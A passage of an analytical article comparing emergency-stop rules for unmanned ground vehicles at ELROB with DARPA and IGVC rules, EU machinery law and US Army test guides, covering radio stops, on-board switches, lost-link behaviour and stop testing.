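Each team installs its own radio stop and may not compete unless the stop works. It must halt the vehicle immediately and apply brakes that hold it on a slope, which IGVC does not require. The wiring must survive damp, dust and vibration. A loose connection apparently stopped the Overbot's engine in 2005.

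The stopped state should latch so that nobody can end it by accident. The vehicle should be ready to move off promptly after a stop, because officials may call for many stops in one trial, each lasting up to several minutes. ELROB therefore uses a single state for the two jobs that DARPA split between pause and disable modes. Anyone standing beside a stopped vehicle has to assume it is ready to drive.

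Each vehicle must "additionally" carry an emergency stop on its body, which puts it into the same state. At least one switch and its label must be easy to see and reach from anywhere around the vehicle, and people must be able to press it while the vehicle moves at walking pace. DARPA's April 2003 rules required almost the same thing. Both sets of rules also require five seconds of warning before a vehicle moves and include a threat to damage any vehicle that ignores a stop command. ELROB's organisers probably adapted DARPA's text, including the requirement for an on-board stop. Neither DARPA nor ELROB gives a reason for that requirement.

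ELROB's rules require an on-board switch on "each vehicle", regardless of weight. Their 75 kg threshold applies only to towing and recovery equipment. DARPA's Triage Challenge, by contrast, requires no button on platforms of 10 kg or less. Taken literally, "each vehicle" includes even the small drones that teams may bring, though the organisers almost certainly did not intend people to press a button on a drone in flight.

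A vehicle in the supervised autonomy class may carry a safety driver if the organisers agree beforehand. To enter the stopped state, the driver must stop the vehicle completely, put on the handbrake and select neutral, if the vehicle has these. The vehicle must still have an external switch.

ELROB sets no minimum range for the radio stop, which matters little when its holder travels with the vehicle. It matters more that ELROB's rules on the stop, unlike those for DARPA's races, do not require the vehicle to halt when it loses the signal. If the assistant's transmitter has a flat battery, the vehicle may keep driving, leaving only the switch on its body to stop it.

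### A team member with the transmitter

The assistant must press the stop in an emergency without waiting for instructions. Each press counts against the team in the evaluation, and officials may abort the trial after a set number of presses. IGVC penalises stops by students but not by judges, whereas ELROB's rules make no such distinction, so an assistant gains nothing by waiting for an official's order. The assistant still has a reason to delay, because the vehicle may recover without a press.

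Officials can order a stop for safety or operational reasons, but the assistant has to carry it out. Suppose a vehicle is moving at 10 km/h and brakes at 5 m/s², as in the earlier examples. If the assistant notices the problem and reacts in 1.5 seconds, the vehicle stops within about 5 metres. If an official notices first and takes 1.5 seconds to give the order, and the assistant takes another 1.5 seconds to react, the vehicle travels about 9 metres before stopping.

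The assistant may also have to work on the vehicle by hand when the operator asks for help. The two are not allowed to speak directly and must pass messages through the officials, so an operator who cannot see the vehicle could send a driving command while the assistant is leaning over it. The rules require the assistant to activate the stop before intervening unasked in an emergency, but they do not repeat this for help the operator has requested. Pressing the on-board switch first would be sensible in both cases.

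People may also spend a long time next to a vehicle at the start. Each vehicle must be enabled within five minutes of entering the starting area and may then have to wait there for up to half an hour.

### Lights and radio channels

ELROB requires every vehicle to have flashing amber lights visible from all sides. The lights must flash whenever the vehicle is switched on, and the vehicle may not move until they have been flashing for five seconds. Because the lights never go off, this delay protects people only when the vehicle is first switched on, and a vehicle that has been in the stopped state for several minutes can drive away with no new warning. DARPA's vehicles, by contrast, had to repeat their warning after every stop. ELROB's section on warning devices does not require a horn.

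Teams are responsible for finding out and obeying the host country's radio regulations. ELROB publishes the frequencies that teams report but does no "frequency management". A team can use the list to see whether another team is on its channel, but neither has to change. Formula Student's officials, by contrast, can switch a car's radio stop to separate race frequencies. Interference is one of the most likely reasons for a stop command not to arrive, so ELROB's lack of a lost-signal rule is more worrying when nobody manages the channels.

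### Whether European machinery law covers these vehicles

ELROB requires teams to comply with all applicable safety regulations. For machinery, the main ones are the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) and *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which is due to replace the directive in January 2027. Both set safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a machine or put it into service.

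The regulation does not apply to several kinds of vehicle seen at robot trials, namely motor vehicles intended only for competition, machinery specially designed for military or police purposes, and research machinery for temporary use in laboratories. Exhibitors may also show a non-compliant machine at a demonstration if a sign makes clear that it does not comply and adequate measures protect people.

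A company that sells robots to fire brigades would have to comply with the law. It is less clear whether the law covers a university prototype built for a muddy track, because the prototype isn't used in a laboratory and its makers may intend it for more than competitions. Even where the law does not apply, its requirements are a useful comparison because European governments expect ordinary commercial machines to meet them.

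### Whether radio may be the only emergency stop

The directive and the regulation both require machinery to have "one or more emergency stop devices". Neither distinguishes between wired and wireless devices here, so neither forbids a radio-only stop outright.

The European rules set conditions that are hard for a radio stop to meet. The controls must be quickly accessible, and the stop must work at all times and in every operating mode. A transmitter is quickly accessible only to the person holding it, and it stops working when its battery runs down.

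A paper on the European Commission's website recommends that emergency stop buttons use switches with direct opening action, meaning that the push itself forces the contacts apart, even if they have stuck. A radio transmitter can contain such a switch, but the push does not act on the vehicle's contacts. The receiver has to open those, and they can weld shut.

In both laws, however, the whole section on stopping, including the emergency stop, "does not apply to the travelling function", so the emergency-stop requirement would cover a robot's arm but not its driving. A likely reason is that stopping a moving vehicle safely takes brakes and steering as well as a power cut.

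The driver must be able to slow and stop the vehicle with a main device. Where safety requires it, the vehicle must also have an emergency device with a "fully independent and easily accessible control" in case the main device fails or loses its energy supply. If the main device is a radio stop, a second button on the same transmitter would not be independent.

But both laws count a person who guides a machine by remote control as its driver, and that person may be far from the vehicle. A second transmitter with its own receiver could be independent and easily accessible to them, while a switch on the vehicle's body would be out of reach. ELROB, IGVC and DARPA's races are therefore stricter than the law in requiring a switch on the vehicle. The legal requirement also fits autonomous vehicles poorly, because they have no driver in the ordinary sense.

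### When a lost signal must stop the machine

The two laws differ on lost signals. For cable-less control, the directive requires that "an automatic stop must be activated when correct control signals are not received". The regulation instead requires that a failed or faulty wireless connection not "lead to a hazardous situation".

Unlike the directive, which prescribes an action, the regulation prescribes a result. Stopping is usually the safest response, but a vehicle halfway over a level crossing, for example, should clear the track first. The regulation's general wording allows such exceptions. The manufacturer also has more to justify under it, since a vehicle that keeps moving without a link must be safe by other means.

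The older rule survives for machines that people drive by remote control. Under both laws, such a machine must stop automatically and immediately if:

- the driver loses control;
- it receives a stop signal;
- it detects a fault in a safety-related part;
- no "validation signal" arrives within a specified time.

The validation signal is a keepalive, and neither law sets its time limit.

| | 2006 directive | 2023 regulation |
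|---|---|---|
| Loss of a wireless control signal, any machine | automatic stop | must not create a hazard |
| Loss of the signal while someone drives by remote control | automatic stop | automatic stop |
| Return of a lost connection | covers the power supply only | covers the power supply and the communication link |
| Deliberate interference by outsiders | no specific requirement | must withstand foreseeable attempts |
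| Autonomous mobile machinery | not defined | defined, with its own requirements |
| Emergency stop as a substitute for other protection | not allowed | not allowed |

The regulation requires particular attention to unexpected starts when a lost connection returns. DARPA's February 2003 draft had vehicles restart themselves when their link came back, which would have been hard to reconcile with this requirement if anyone was near the vehicle. Automatic restarts are legal if they do not lead to a hazardous situation, so a vehicle alone behind a fence could still use one.

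The requirement on deliberate interference also affects radio stops. A keepalive protects against jamming but not against forged messages, because a receiver that accepts a forged keepalive will let the vehicle keep moving. Both laws require remote-controlled machines to respond only to their intended control units, but a simple address in each message may not keep out someone who has copied it.

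### Autonomous vehicles and their supervisors

The European Union's regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as a mobile machine with a mode in which it ensures its own essential safety functions without a person constantly involved. Such a machine must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or detect people, domestic animals and obstacles near it. If the manufacturer's risk assessment calls for both, it must do both.

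These requirements protect people without relying on anyone to press a button. Both laws state that emergency stops must be a backup to other protective measures "and not a substitute for them". Designers must first remove hazards where they can and then protect people from those that remain. Giving the supervisor a good radio stop would not justify leaving obstacle detection off an unfenced vehicle.

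Under both laws, designers should also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This is a general ergonomic principle that the laws do not connect with emergency stops, but it applies well to anyone supervising a vehicle with a radio stop, such as DARPA's chase drivers in 2007.

Where relevant, the regulation also requires an autonomous machine to have a supervisory function, which lets a remote supervisor receive information and alerts and order the machine to stop, start or move to a safe position, but not drive it freely. The machine must not be able to operate while this function is inactive. A long loss of contact could arguably make the function inactive, in which case this rule would have prevented the robots in DARPA's underground contest from exploring out of radio range.

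One part of the requirement looks like a drafting mistake. The supervisor's orders, including the order to stop, may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movements and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are operational. This is sensible for starting the machine. Read literally, though, it would also disable the remote stop when a camera failed or the obstacle sensors broke, and either failure would be a good reason to stop the machine. DARPA's February 2003 draft instead required a judge who lost sight of a vehicle to order a stop.

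Another requirement partly addresses this problem. Protective devices must either remain fully effective or give a stop command, so the machine should stop by itself if its obstacle sensors break. A designer can also fit a radio emergency stop that is separate from the supervisory function and works regardless of what the supervisor can see.

### How an American proving ground tests its stops

Unmanned ground vehicles have historically had "a high incidence of uncontrolled movement", according to the US Army's *Testing of Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2008), a guide from Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland. The causes include radio interference, mechanical failures and software design. Testers therefore need precautions that a test of a manned vehicle would not normally require. This history is a direct reason to distrust a driverless vehicle's ordinary controls, and neither the law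 nor ELROB's rules give one.

The guide gives no figures or incidents to support this, but it comes from a centre that tests such vehicles. The guide covers both human-steered and self-driving machines, from throwable robots weighing a quarter of a pound to 70-ton vehicles.

Each vehicle must have a second emergency stop with its own power supply, as a backup to the one built into the vehicle. It must be completely independent of the operator's controls and of any on-board computer that helps to command the vehicle. Balto's two radio stops would not meet this requirement because they shared one program. A fail-safe mechanical device must also apply the brakes, which would have ruled out the Overbot's emergency brake because it needed power from the battery.

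An independent observer must be able to trigger the backup stop, whether from the command vehicle, a chase vehicle or elsewhere. The Army's two stops therefore differ from ELROB's. They are separate control paths, and a remote stop can meet the guide's requirement for the second, without a switch on the vehicle's body.

| | ELROB's draft for 2026 | US Army guide, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | radio stop and a switch on the vehicle | built-in stop and an independent backup |
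| Person who can trigger a stop from a distance | the team's technical assistant | independent observer |
| Power for the stop | no separate supply required | separate supply for the backup |
| Brakes | must hold the vehicle on a slope | applied by a fail-safe mechanical device |
| Lost control link | no requirement in the stop rules | vehicle must remain under control and be able to stop safely |
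| Warning | amber lights whenever the vehicle is on | strobe while it runs remotely or by itself, and an alarm as it starts to move on medium and large vehicles |
| Radio channels | each team's responsibility | test director requests them through the local frequency manager |

The Army's separate observer avoids the conflict of interest that ELROB's technical assistant has. But if the backup stop works by radio, interference that disturbs the control link might also block a stop command, particularly if the two use nearby frequencies. The guide suggests that testers use software to predict where either link will be weak. It also advises against testing a vehicle where other experimental systems are being tested, which is normal at a competition.

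The US Army's *Safe Operation of Mobile Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2010) explains in more detail how to test the stops. It covers only remotely operated vehicles. If such a vehicle could injure or kill someone, testers must install the independent stop and check it before any other test or training. They restrain or confine the vehicle, run its wheels or tracks as if for a slow, wide turn, and trigger a stop. They repeat this for every available means of emergency shutdown, including radio stops and panic buttons.

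For the lost-link test, the testers connect the control unit to the vehicle by cable, through a device that weakens the signal by a set amount. They operate the vehicle repeatedly, weakening the signal a little more each time, until the link fails. They then leave the vehicle alone for three minutes, or for 20% longer than its programmed response to a lost link, whichever is longer. A vehicle programmed to wait five minutes would be left for six. The delay gives any undocumented behaviour time to appear.

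Next the testers strengthen the signal in steps half as large, waiting 30 seconds after each, and record what the vehicle does when the link returns. IGVC's qualification has no such test. The Army's method would reveal a vehicle that stopped correctly when it lost the link but drove off without warning when the signal recovered. The test needs only a cable and an adjustable attenuator, so a competition could run it in a workshop.

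The testers must also keep people at set distances in front of, beside and behind the vehicle, based on where it could go if it moved at full throttle without a command. For vehicles controlled through a cable, the 2008 guide calls for a solid barrier between the operator and the vehicle until testers trust the controller.

Finally, the testers report whether the vehicle's indicators show both its operator and the person holding the independent stop that it is safe to approach. Spectators must stay outside the danger zone until someone has made the vehicle safe and checked it. ELROB's amber lights would not help with that check, because they flash the same way whether the vehicle is driving, stopped or about to move.
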